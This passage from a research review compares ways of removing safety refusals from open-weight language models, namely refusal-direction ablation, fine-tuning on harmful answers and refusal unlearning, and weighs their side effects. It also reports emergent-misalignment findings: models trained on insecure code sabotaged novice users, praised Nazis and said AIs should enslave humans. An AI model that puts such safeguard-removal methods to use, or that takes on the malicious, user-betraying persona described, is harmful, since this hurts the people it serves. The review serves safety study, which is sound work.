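| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 39.3 / 26.5 / 28.8 | 54.7 / 60.1 / 61.0 | 22.7 / 26.7 / 50.7 | 73.5 / 76.5 / 31.9 |

### Factual errors and ordinary skills

Halloran tested the models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The error rate rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points after ablation and 8.9 points after fine-tuning. In a second test, the models summarized what people had said about a given topic at city council meetings, and GPT-4o checked each summary against the transcript. The share of summaries with factual errors fell by 1.7 points after ablation but rose by 41.2 points after fine-tuning.

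The small improvement after ablation probably means little. It comes almost entirely from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, whose error rate fell by 11.4 points, and the average change across the other five models was close to zero. The test has 150 summarization tasks, so a change of one or two points can result from only a few summaries. The deterioration after fine-tuning appeared in every model and is far too large to explain this way.

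General performance, averaged over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, fell by 2.2% after ablation and by 13.4% after fine-tuning (again in relative terms). Fine-tuning reduced instruction following the most. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.9 on this test originally, 80.3 after ablation and 30.9 after fine-tuning. Without this test, the average loss from fine-tuning shrinks to about 9%, while the loss from ablation rises to just under 3%.

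Halloran writes that fine-tuning reduced general performance more than ablation did in all the models, but in the study's own figures the reasoning Qwen3-4B lost 5.4% after ablation and only 2.8% after fine-tuning. Ablation also removed much less refusal from this model than fine-tuning did. After ablation, the three instruction-tuned models lost only 0.3% on average, while the three reasoning models lost 4.0%. Both reasoning Qwen models also lost more on a set of grade-school science questions after ablation than after fine-tuning. Losses of this size are not unusual, since *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a 2026 study of refusal removal in 42 modified models, reports average capability changes between −4.2 and +0.9 points.

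The two DeepSeek models allow the fairest comparison because each refused at similar rates after either method. Fine-tuning reduced general performance by 14.3% in the Llama version and 14.9% in the Qwen version, while ablation reduced it by 1.1% and 5.5%. Fine-tuning also raised summarization errors by 66 points in the Llama version and 28 in the Qwen version. Ablation lowered them slightly in the Llama version and raised them by 4 points in the Qwen version. But on TruthfulQA, both methods raised errors by 5 to 7 points and were less than a point apart in each model, so much of ablation's advantage on that test comes from the instruction-tuned models. The rise in errors after ablation is consistent with the criminal-court study, where ablation also lowered the TruthfulQA score.

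Halloran also tested whether the altered models had become more useful to an attacker. In one test, each model wrote prompts meant to make two target models misbehave. All six ablated models succeeded more often than their originals against both targets. The fine-tuned models did worse than their originals in six of the twelve comparisons, although the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B succeeded more often than the ablated version against both targets.

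The second test was CyberSecEval 3, a set of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. After fine-tuning, the reasoning Qwen3-4B refused less than half as many StrongREJECT requests as before, but the share of cyberattack requests it usefully answered fell from 80.5% to 60.1%. This is the clearest example of a model losing skill while refusing less. Ablated models scored higher than fine-tuned ones in all six comparisons, but by 0.2 points or less in two of them. Some models also had little room to improve on this test. The original Llama-3.1-8B, which refused nearly everything in StrongREJECT, already helped with 98.1% of the cyberattack requests.

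### Did the harmful examples do the damage?

Halloran concludes that ablation produces more capable malicious assistants than this kind of fine-tuning does, which is mostly right for these models. But the result doesn't show that harmful examples damage a model more than ablation does, because the fine-tuned models also learned from far more book text than harmful examples, and Halloran trained all of them with a single, fairly aggressive setup.

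The fine-tuned models got much worse at following instructions and at summarizing transcripts without inventing things. Both losses would be expected even without the harmful examples, because a model that spends most of its training continuing passages from books gets little practice at doing what a user asks. The smaller losses on multiple-choice tests could also have occurred without the harmful examples, if the training was intensive enough to overwrite some of what the models knew.

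Fine-tuning the original models on the book text alone, with everything else the same, would test this. Halloran did not run this control.

The study does include some fine-tuning on harmless data, but only of models that ablation had already altered. Halloran trained them on a large set of ordinary instructions and answers to see if this would make them safer. Refusals came back in every model, and the reasoning Qwen2.5-14B refused more than it had originally. Success at writing attacks fell by an average of 37.5% or 45.3% (the paper gives both figures). Neither factual errors nor general performance changed drastically, so fine-tuning does not necessarily ruin a model. However, this training used instructions instead of book text, made much smaller changes to the weights at each step, and contained no deliberately harmful examples. Any of these differences could explain why it did less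 damage.

Refusal's return is surprising because harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusal. One possible explanation is that weight ablation only stops the existing weights from writing along the refusal direction, and further training changes those weights and may let them write along it again. This doesn't explain why training on harmless examples would cause that change.

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about the role of harmful examples. They used six techniques to fine-tune four open-weight chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same 390 harmful questions. Four techniques taught the models to imitate harmful answers. The other two taught them to prefer a harmful answer to a refusal, and one of these also included imitation. All six trained a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged. Zhang and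 colleagues define "misalignment" as giving unsafe answers to unsafe questions, so their results cover compliance and capability but not emergent misalignment.

Before fine-tuning, the models gave unsafe answers to 29% of the test questions on average. The most common form of imitation training raised this to 59% and lowered the average score on four capability tests by about 6 points. Combining preference training with imitation raised it to 75% but lowered capability by only about 1 point. Both techniques used the same harmful questions, so this difference is hard to explain if learning from harmful answers itself makes a model less capable. Halloran had used a technique close to the common form of imitation, which was one of the two that lowered capability the most in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

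The training objective may not be the only reason the preference techniques did little damage, because Zhang and colleagues also used smaller training steps for both. Two of the imitation techniques did little damage too, though one of them had hardly increased compliance. The technique that used preference alone raised the average capability score by 1 point, but it left unsafe answers at 42%, so it had changed the models less. Small differences in these averages also mean little. The math scores move in steps of about 1.6 points, as they would if the test had only 64 problems, and eight more correct answers from one model account for most of the 1-point gain.

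Zhang and colleagues trace the larger losses mainly to Llama-3.1-8B, which often stopped giving answers in the required format. After the common form of imitation training, 21.6% of its outputs on a yes-or-no reading test had the wrong format and counted as errors. This looks like the same weakness in following instructions that Halloran found in a study that used no book text. Format errors can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-4-9B lost as much on average as Llama did (8.7 points), including 16 points on a test of everyday physical reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not see the format problem in other models.

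The number of weights trained doesn't seem to determine how much refusal is removed. When Zhang and colleagues trained all the weights to imitate harmful answers, unsafe answers reached 71%. The combined technique produced slightly more while changing less than 1% as many weights. Imitation training through added weights had almost no effect on Gemma-2-9B's refusals, but the model gave unsafe answers to 80% of the questions after the combined technique. A researcher who tried only imitation training on Gemma would have found very few side effects, largely because the training had failed to remove its refusals.

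The content of the examples had more influence on which refusals disappeared. After effective fine-tuning, the models complied with much the same categories of request, regardless of how much they had differed beforehand. A second set of harmful examples produced a different pattern. Both sets included bad financial advice, but only the first made the models much more willing to give it. How compliance spreads after fine-tuning therefore depends on more than which categories the data includes.

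*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) reports that removing refusals through reward-based training can largely preserve a model's usefulness on ordinary tasks. Together with the combined technique, this finding makes it difficult to treat Halloran's 13.4% loss as typical of training a model to comply.

### Broad and narrow removal in security work

*Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) includes the harmless-data control missing from Halloran's comparison, although on much smaller models. It examines defensive security work, such as repairing vulnerable code, which models sometimes refuse because the requests resemble misuse. Isaac and Gervais altered three Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using runtime ablation and several kinds of fine-tuning. They then tested each version on 30 security tasks, 20 general tasks and 10 harmful requests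 unrelated to authorized work.

Across the three models, the original versions complied with 3 of 30 harmful requests. After training on harmless general examples alone, they complied with 9 of 30, while their score on general tasks rose from 0.74 to 0.88. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusal without making a model worse at ordinary tasks. The higher score may not reflect more skill, though, because answers were scored by fixed rules and the training may have taught the models to phrase their answers to fit those rules.

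Fine-tuning on authorized security tasks removed every refusal on the security test and raised the score from 0.46 to 0.87. The fine-tuned models complied with 4 of the 30 harmful requests. Ablation raised the security score only to 0.50, and the ablated models complied with 14 of the 30 harmful requests.

This does not contradict Halloran, because the security examples never showed an assistant doing harm. Training on them should make a model more willing to accept security tasks, but there is no particular reason to expect it to help with anything else it would refuse. Deleting the single refusal direction affects refusals in many categories at once, which makes it hard to keep the ones a security team wants. That breadth is useful to an evaluator who wants a model that refuses nothing.

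Isaac and Gervais also deleted a random direction as a control. This lowered refusals on security tasks from 17% to 11%, the same drop as deleting the refusal direction, so ablation may affect those tasks only by disturbing the model in a general way. However, the random deletion did not increase compliance with harmful requests, which suggests that the increase after ablation did come from removing refusal. Deleting four refusal-related directions together also left harmful compliance at 3 of 30. That is odd if all four help the model refuse, and it suggests that the result depends heavily on how the researchers estimate the directions.

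The numbers are small enough that even the direction of an effect can change between experiments. In a pilot with fewer tasks, ablation lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's security score from 0.61 to 0.53, but in the main experiment it raised the same model's score from 0.39 to 0.54. The large gain from security training also looks smaller on four repair tasks that Isaac and Gervais checked by running the code, where the original model passed one and the fine-tuned version passed two. The evidence for a difference in compliance is stronger. When they repeated the test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, it complied with 53% of the harmful requests after ablation and 7% after security training.

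### Misalignment and the tone of the training answers

None of these experiments tested for emergent misalignment. A fine-tuned model that misreports a council meeting in nine of ten summaries is unreliable, but nothing suggests that the errors are malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that would suit a repeat of the comparison. It scores eight kinds of misaligned behavior as well as capability, coherence and refusal, and it uses matched harmless controls.

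The most direct comparison so far of how the two methods affect misalignment is an informal one, in a comment under an online post about helpful-only models. The commenter described a week of experiments on whether removing refusals makes a model malevolent. They wrote that ablation was "quite surgical" and left the models' original tendencies in place, but that the models still refused some requests. They reported that full compliance usually required supervised fine-tuning on compliant answers to harmful requests, which produced some emergent misalignment and slightly more power-seeking. The comment gives no data, model names or test questions, so nobody else can check the size of these effects.

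The account is consistent with the prediction that ablation interrupts refusal without changing the persona. But it has the same weakness as some of Halloran's results, because the ablated models still refused some requests and the fine-tuned ones complied more fully. A fairer test would stop fine-tuning once a model refuses as often as its ablated counterpart, then compare the two.

The commenter also reported that training on examples of what they called everyday harm, such as making weapons or drugs, was enough to produce most of the misalignment, and that adding requests about torture or genocide did not increase it. The style of the answers mattered far more. Misalignment stayed much lower when the answers gave plain instructions in a neutral tone than when the assistant sounded obedient or enthusiastic about helping. In the original post's experiments, the amount of misalignment also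 depended on where the compliant answers came from.

If the observation about style holds up, it suggests that the model learns less from the harmful information than from the apparent character of the assistant giving it. An assistant that sounds delighted to help someone hurt a neighbor is a different character from one that answers like a reference book, even if both give the same facts. The persona account would predict this effect of style. The erosion account explains it less easily, since both kinds of answer break the same safety rule.

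Tone is another possible explanation. A model trained on eager answers will probably sound eager in reply to neutral questions too, and a judge model may give a gushing or servile reply a worse alignment score even when it recommends nothing harmful. To rule this out, the commenter would have had to rewrite the replies in a neutral tone before grading them, or count only those that contained a harmful suggestion, but the comment mentions neither check.

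## Before-and-after tests of deleting the refusal direction

The simplest way to look for side effects of ablation is to give a model the same task before and after the edit. If the task has nothing to do with refusal, a precise edit should not change the results. Such tests in 2025 and 2026 found changes in judgment, mathematics and truthfulness, but the changes varied a lot between models.

### Bets on the stock market

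The largest of these tests, in Fafuła's *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), is about investing. It used a simulated fund on the Warsaw Stock Exchange in which language models play analysts, write briefs and argue for and against each stock. Fafuła gave the saved briefs and arguments to four models: the official versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, and an ablated version of each from a single publisher. The models had to bet on whether a stock would go up or down, rate their confidence from 0 to 1, and write one sentence against their own decision. Each model made 5,400 decisions (60 stocks over 18 weeks, repeated five times), for a total of 21,600.

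None of the four models ever refused the task, so differences between the ablated models and the originals can't come from questions that only the ablated models answered. Because weekly stock movements are close to unpredictable, a steady difference in bets is more likely to reflect inclination than skill.

Ablated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and ablated Qwen did so 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The market rose over the whole period, but both versions of each model received the same evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell (9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen). The extra optimism did not improve judgment. Ablated Gemma earned more than the original in rising weeks and lost more in falling ones, as expected from betting on rises more often.

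Ablation also changed how the models expressed doubt. In the sentences where they argued against their own decisions, explicit words of doubt fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen. Words of concession such as "although" became more common in both. The combined rate of both kinds of words rose slightly in Gemma and fell in Qwen, so whether ablated Gemma expresses less doubt depends on which words are counted.

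Average stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. Gemma's fall is tiny but consistent. The share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower grew from 16% to 30%, and a drop of 0.05 in each of those extra decisions would lower the average by about 0.008. Fafuła argues that the opposite changes are evidence against a simple loss of inhibition, which should have made both models more confident. The argument would be stronger if Gemma's confidence had fallen more.

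Before collecting the data, Fafuła registered three predictions, that ablated models would bet on more rises, give fewer low confidence ratings and use fewer words of doubt. The data confirmed only the first. The second used a cutoff of 0.45 for low confidence, and the models rated almost none of their decisions that low. Ablated models did use fewer explicit words of doubt, but Fafuła wrote the word list after the run and so reports that result as exploratory. The registered predictions did not include the opposite shifts in average confidence.

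A loss of skill probably doesn't explain the optimism. Every reply had the required format, and the two Qwen versions followed the detailed instructions equally well. Ablated Gemma's replies were a little less careful than the original's. In 85% of cases, they named a concrete price or level that would change the conclusion, down from 95%.

It is less certain that the refusal direction itself is responsible. Fafuła did not test a model with an unrelated direction deleted, so any edit of similar size might have shifted the bets. Isaac and Gervais's random-direction control showed why such a comparison matters. The publisher of the ablated models also hasn't fully described how it makes them.

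Differences in software can look like effects of ablation too. Fafuła discarded the first run of ablated Gemma because the publisher had supplied an outdated prompt template, which garbled the model's instructions. An earlier pilot, which compared two versions of a model compressed by different programs, suggested that ablation removed low-confidence decisions. In the clean comparison, ablated Gemma made more of them than the original. Anyone who downloads an ablated model and compares it with the original could make the same mistake without noticing.

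The optimism is surprising because Arditi and colleagues found that ablation barely changed answers to harmless instructions. The models' five repeated bets on each stock were unanimous more than 90% of the time, so much of the shift probably came from stocks on which a model went from consistently betting on a fall to consistently betting on a rise. Close decisions might be easier to tip, but these results suggest there were few of them. The briefs are full of warnings about risk, so they may also activate the refusal direction more than ordinary instructions do. Fafuła proposes measuring how the direction relates to optimism and caution inside each model, but has not yet done so.

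This is a change of disposition, a general tendency in how a model decides, but it isn't yet misalignment. An adviser can lose a client money by being too optimistic, or miss a rise by being too cautious, without wishing the client harm. The task gave the models no opportunity to deceive anyone or seek power. It also had them play one role in one language, Polish, so the optimism could be specific to that role or part of a broader tendency to be positive or agreeable.

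### Mathematics and software security

The usual worry about ablation is that it makes a model less capable. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four public ablation tools across 16 chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For three of the models, it also compared benchmark scores before and after editing with three of the tools. General knowledge and commonsense scores never changed by more than 1.6 points, but changes in grade-school math scores ranged from +1.5 to −18.8 points.

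Both ends of that range come from Yi-1.5-9B, which originally solved 70.9% of the problems. It solved 52.1% after editing with a tool that searches through many possible edits, and 72.4% after editing with a simpler tool. The next largest loss was 4.5 points, in another model edited with the searching tool. The standard error of a math score was about 1.3 points, so sampling error could explain most of the other changes but not the large drop in Yi.

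Young suggests that math and refusal may depend on overlapping parts of the model. But if the overlap were unavoidable, the two simpler tools should have hurt Yi's math too. Perhaps they didn't because they removed less refusal, but Young's main results give refusal rates only for the tool that hurt Yi's math, which left the model refusing 25 of 100 harmful requests. Without matching figures for the other two, we can't tell whether the damage came from removing refusal itself or from a bad edit.

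The test also accepted only answers in a strict format. Some of Yi's loss could therefore come from incorrectly formatted answers, as happened with Llama in Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Young ran each edit only once, so it is unclear whether repeating the search would produce the same loss.

Ablation can make a model more useful on tasks it tends to refuse. A July 2026 comparison tested original models and publicly released ablated versions from the Gemma and Qwen families on software-security tasks. When repairing vulnerable Java code, the ablated Gemma produced usable patches in 67.8% of cases, compared with 29.9% for the original, and patches that compiled in 32.8%, compared with 9.0%. The ablated Qwen was also better at finding the vulnerable line, but it ranked the right line first only 7.0% of the time, up from 4.1% for the original.

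Part of Gemma's gain may come from refusing less, since a model that declines to write a patch can't produce one that compiles. But this may not explain all of the gain, because among usable patches, about 48% of the ablated model's compiled, compared with 30% of the original's. The ablated model's usable patches may have been for easier code, though, and a patch that compiles doesn't necessarily fix the vulnerability. Isaac and Gervais found a much smaller gain from ablation in their own security tests.

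Editing a model to remove refusals can also reduce unnecessary ones, a side effect many users would want. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* also tested its edited models on 350 harmless prompts, many written to sound dangerous. Of the 42 main edited models, 41 refused significantly fewer of these prompts than their originals. A before-and-after test that includes such prompts can therefore show a rise in usefulness even if the model's underlying skill has fallen a little.

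### Popular falsehoods and what the model still represents

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, with questions such as what happens if you swallow chewing gum. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation lowered scores slightly but consistently, for example by 1.4 points in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 3.5 points in Yi-34B. Halloran's ablated models showed a similar loss. The models might have lost some knowledge, or they might still represent the truth but be more likely to repeat popular falsehoods.

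In an informal analysis posted online, the author tried to tell these explanations apart in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the benchmark's usual multiple-choice version, a reader can often find the right answer without seeing the question, because several of the wrong options mean nearly the same thing. The author therefore used only the best true answer and the best false answer to each of 790 questions, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability.

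The author also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's activations whether a statement is true. The probe was right 87.3% of the time before ablation and 86.7% after it, an insignificant change. But the share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer fell from 49.9% to 46.3%. Ablation therefore shifted the model's answers toward falsehoods while hardly affecting the information about truth that the probe could find. Differences in length, word frequency and fluency between the true and false answers did not explain the shift.

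The loss was larger when the models wrote their own answers. Ablation raised the share of questions on which Qwen stated at least one falsehood from 18.6% to 30.6%, and raised Llama-3.1-8B's share from 42.2% to 47.7%. Gemma-2-9B hardly changed. The author had predicted this exception because the model had shown no significant loss when choosing between two answers. An answer counted as false only if two judge models agreed. In a blind check, the judges agreed only moderately with human labels, so the change in each model is more reliable than the exact percentages.

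A probe shows that activations contain information that separates true from false statements, but the model may never have used that information to answer questions. The results also don't justify calling the ablated model's answers lies. The original Qwen preferred the falsehood on about half of the questions too, and nothing in the results suggests an attempt to mislead.

Ablation may have changed the free-form results partly by making the model less likely to leave a question unanswered. Such a model would guess more often and state more falsehoods, even without favoring false answers over true ones. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star," the original Qwen answered that the tune had no recorded composer, while the ablated version confidently named the wrong person. Invented details like this accounted for much of the increase in falsehoods. More frequent guessing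 can't explain the results with two fixed answers, though, because the model could not leave those questions unanswered.

The author argues that the standard check on an ablated model would miss this loss. That check uses KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of possible next tokens have moved from those of the original model. If p is the original probability of a token and q is its probability after the edit, then

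KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. People who ablate models usually calculate this for the first token of answers to ordinary, harmless prompts. The edited Qwen scored 0.034, which looks negligible, but those prompts don't ask about popular falsehoods.

Even on the right questions, a small divergence could hide a changed answer. Suppose a model must choose between two answers, and an edit lowers the probability of the true one from 0.55 to 0.45. The preferred answer changes, but the divergence is only

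0.55 × log(0.55 / 0.45) + 0.45 × log(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ 0.02

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* supports the same conclusion. Across 56 edited models, first-token divergence had almost no correlation with the change in capability (−0.03). Divergence measured on the original model's complete answers had a stronger correlation (−0.48), and models with larger divergences tended to lose more capability.

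### Is a crude edit to blame?

These losses may come from imprecise editing, in which case deleting refusal more precisely would avoid them. In *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, Cristofano (2026) argues that the usual refusal direction also contains parts of unrelated skills and writing styles. The paper supports this mainly with measures of how well edited models predict text, which may miss changes in behavior.

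The TruthfulQA analysis tested a version of the objection on Qwen3.5-27B by comparing two ablated versions of the model. One was a popular release that used a direction chosen by a rule of thumb, with no check for damage. The author made the other with Arditi and colleagues' procedure, which screens out directions with large side effects. Before running the comparison, the author predicted that the cruder method caused about three quarters of the loss on TruthfulQA.

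The prediction was badly wrong. On one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the original scored 58.4, the crude release 51.3 and the careful version 52.2. Choosing the direction carefully recovered less than 1 of the 7 points lost. The careful version refused none of 39 harmful requests, while the crude release refused 18% and the original 90%, so remaining refusals don't explain the careful version's slightly higher score.

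This is decent evidence that the crude release's shortcuts did not cause most of the loss in this model. But both versions deleted a direction found in basically the same way, as a difference between average activations, and a direction found differently might do less damage. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that a refined direction reduced the TruthfulQA loss by about 40%. The comparison of the two versions also used the multiple-choice format that the author criticizes elsewhere.

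The loss may depend more on the model than on how carefully the ablation is done. In the two-answer test, Yi-1.5-9B and Gemma-2-9B showed no significant loss after careful ablation, but Llama-3.1-8B, which is similar in size, did. The author suggests that the refusal direction may overlap with a direction for truth in some models but not in others. Measuring that overlap would test this directly, but the analysis did not do so.

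### Refusals that remain in newer models

All these comparisons are harder to interpret if the edit removes only some of a model's refusals. The developer of one removal method has claimed that deleting refusal directions is becoming less effective on new models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested this on five pairs of older and newer models from the same families. It applied three or four versions of direction-based removal to each model, with the same limit on first-token divergence and about the same amount of searching. A judge model then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts.

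The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused, with the older model first. The figures after removal are averages over the direction-based methods. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Pair | Before removal | After removal | Change after removal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 / 89.9 | 31.3 / 42.1 | +10.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 / 89.3 | 61.4 / 66.1 | +4.7 |
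| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 / 84.1 | 21.5 / 58.3 | +36.9 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7 / 73.6 | 14.5 / 13.2 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 / 88.5 | 24.8 / 42.1 | +17.3 |

After the refusal direction was deleted, the newer OLMo model kept far more of its refusals than the older one (the 95% interval for the increase was 22.1 to 51.7 points). The newer Mistral model kept about as many as the older one, although it had refused 17.9 points more before the deletion.

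Those intervals have to account for random variation in the search as well as in the choice of prompts. In the study, repeating the search on the smallest pair with a different random seed changed residual refusal by a median of 9.4 points, and once by 25.2. For Mistral, the change on the 772 prompts from public test sets was −1.6 points, with an interval of −3.5 to +0.2 that doesn't include variation from the search. An interval as wide as OLMo's would run from roughly −16 to +14 around the overall figure of −1.2, so a moderate change in either direction remains possible.

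Once the study allowed for variation between searches, the differences in the larger Qwen pair and in Gemma were also compatible with zero. The difference in the smallest pair was still incompatible with zero, but that result depended on how the study modeled the variation. Gemma's result also varied with the choice of prompts. The newer Gemma model kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one on requests for malicious code, but 6.8 points less on the public test sets. Of the five pairs, only OLMo gives fairly robust evidence that deleting refusal directions became less effective.

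The newer OLMo model may not be especially resistant to refusal removal in general. After a broader edit that doesn't rely on a refusal direction, the older model still refused 13.3% of the prompts and the newer one 10.8%. A modified version of the newer model, publicly released by someone else, refused only 0.7%, and its average capability was within a point of the original's. The percentages in the table therefore show what a limited search achieved, not necessarily the lowest refusal rate each model can reach.

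Removing the refusals that remain after an edit may require a stronger edit, which can have larger side effects. In Gemma-4-31B, normalization steps inside the model restore part of the deleted direction. Adjusting one method to correct for this lowered the model's refusal rate by 19.9 points, but its average capability fell 21.4 points below the original's and its score on one coding test fell by 53 points. The same correction lowered the newer OLMo model's refusal rate by 7.5 points, and the study reports no comparable loss in capability.

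### Whether ablated models become malicious

Before-and-after tests are good at finding unexpected changes, because the original model provides a baseline for every question, but they are worse at explaining them. Most of the tests above lacked a control edit, and several used only one ablated copy of each model, so they can't separate the effect of deleting refusal from the effects of a particular edit. The choice of edit can matter a lot, as the Yi math result shows.

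None of these studies tested for emergent misalignment. The stock-bet and TruthfulQA results weaken the claim that ablation leaves a model's disposition unchanged, but they don't show that it creates a malicious persona.

The side effects these studies found could complicate a test for misalignment. For example, an ablated model asked about a folk remedy might confidently repeat a popular but dangerous belief. A judge that grades answers for harm might count this as misaligned, although the model has only become more willing to state a falsehood. Excessive optimism could lead to the same error on questions about money or risky plans. Researchers would need to read the harmful answers and separate mistaken advice from threats, deception or contempt for the user.

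Such a test would require little new work, because Fafuła's four models are publicly available and only the control with an unrelated direction deleted is missing.

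## Training experiments with harmful or wrong answers

Researchers have rarely tested ablated models for malice but have often tested fine-tuned ones. The results depend heavily on whether the assistant in the training examples complies with harmful requests or responds to ordinary requests with answers that could hurt the user.

### Obeying a harmful request and betraying an ordinary one

Sabotaging a user is stronger evidence of a malicious persona than complying with a harmful request. An obedient assistant with no scruples would write a virus for someone who asked for one. But it would have no reason to give a beginner a login page with a hidden security hole, because that would be acting against the person it is supposed to serve.

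Flawed code can be much stronger evidence of malice than compliance with a harmful request, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a malicious assistant starts out 1,000 times less likely than an obedient one. If both would fulfill a harmful request 90% of the time, an example of compliance doesn't change the odds. Now suppose a malicious assistant would hide a flaw in ordinary code half the time, while an obedient one would make the same mistake 1% of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1 to 20 after one example and 2.5 to 1 after two.

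Fine-tuning may have an effect similar to calculating odds like this, though it doesn't do the calculation. *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* (2026), an online post, favors the theory that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that each later training example is evidence about which of them the assistant is.

### Insecure code compared with harmful requests

In a 2025 talk, co-author Owain Evans described Betley and colleagues' experiment from that year. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which novices asked for simple Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model neutral questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes answered normally, but other times it gave dangerous advice, expressed admiration for Nazis or wrote that AIs should enslave humans. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report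 in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* that roughly 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

Two controls link the effect to betrayal of the user. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code requested for educational purposes produced it.

The team also compared the insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests (harmful-completion fine-tuning). The insecure-code model mostly refused harmful requests but gave malicious answers to neutral questions. The jailbroken model showed almost no misalignment on the eight main questions. The blogger yongzx interprets the wider results similarly in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*. The insecure-code model was less safe overall, including on measures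 of deception and unethical behavior in pursuit of rewards, even though it refused more harmful requests. The two models resemble the invented Models A and B, and they show that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals or make it malicious without doing both.

The insecure-code and jailbroken models may differ less in misalignment than the main questions suggest. A reader commenting on an online summary of Turner, Soligo and colleagues' *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) noted that on a separate set of questions, which Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 5.7% of the time and the jailbroken model 5.2%. The reader gave no figure for the original GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether either rate is an increase. If the jailbroken model's rate is an increase, training on harmful requests does cause a little misalignment, as the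 informal experiments with different answer styles also suggested.

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* questions whether the insecure-code model is malicious. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the replicated model proposed making kindness mandatory and setting up "empathy centers." The original GPT-4o would never give that answer, but it is hardly sinister. One odd answer proves little, since even Betley and colleagues' model answered most questions without malice. But this one does show that fine-tuning can make a model stranger in ways that a misalignment score doesn't capture.

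Fine-tuning on harmful completions also seems to leave a model's ability to recognize harm intact. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian et al. (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. Afterwards the models complied with most harmful requests, but simple classifiers trained on their late-layer activations still ranked a harmful request above a benign one more than 97% of the time. Part of that accuracy could come from differences in topic between the harmful and benign requests, but the result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment.

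### Unlearning refusals in one category

Training on compliant answers makes a model unlearn its refusals and also teaches it to imitate harmful text. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested the unlearning alone in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*. They collected refusals written by two 7-billion-parameter models, from the Mistral and Qwen families, and trained each model to make those refusals less likely, without showing it any harmful answers.

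They did this once for cybersecurity and once for "safety," a category drawn from several general collections of harmful requests. The table gives, in order, the percentage of requests each model refused before unlearning, after unlearning cybersecurity refusals, and after unlearning safety refusals.

| Category | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 / 6.0 / 10.0 | 93.0 / 10.0 / 13.0 |
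| Safety | 94.0 / 64.0 / 36.6 | 98.0 / 91.0 / 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 / 94.5 / 39.5 | 100 / 94.5 / 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 / 99.0 / 96.5 | 100 / 100 / 71.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 / 39.6 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 41.7 / 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 / 28.0 / 9.5 | 32.0 / 32.0 / 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 / 23.7 / 16.7 | 35.0 / 24.6 / 7.0 |

Unlearning safety refusals affected other categories much more than unlearning cybersecurity refusals did. In each model, it lowered refusals by more than 15 points in four of the six other categories. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had an effect that large only once, when it lowered Mistral's safety refusals by 30 points. In Mistral, unlearning safety refusals removed nearly as many cybersecurity refusals as targeting them directly did.

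This is probably because the safety category is so broad. Mushtaq and colleagues found that in an early layer of Mistral, the direction for safety overlapped with the activations for every other category, while the direction for cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety. The two categories are harder to compare in Qwen, because they had to train all of its weights to unlearn safety refusals but only a small set of added weights for cybersecurity.

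Fine-tuning the models on compliant answers also reduced refusals in much the same categories. After this training on safety requests, Mistral refused 17% of cybersecurity requests and 45% of bias questions. Losing refusals outside the target category therefore doesn't depend on imitating harmful text. Mixing refusals from the other categories into the unlearning data restored all of Mistral's lost cybersecurity refusals but only some of its lost bias refusals.

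Mushtaq and colleagues counted refusals and asked no neutral questions, so they measured the spread of compliance, not malice. Despite the paper's title, their results don't show emergent misalignment as Betley and colleagues measured it.

### Wrong advice

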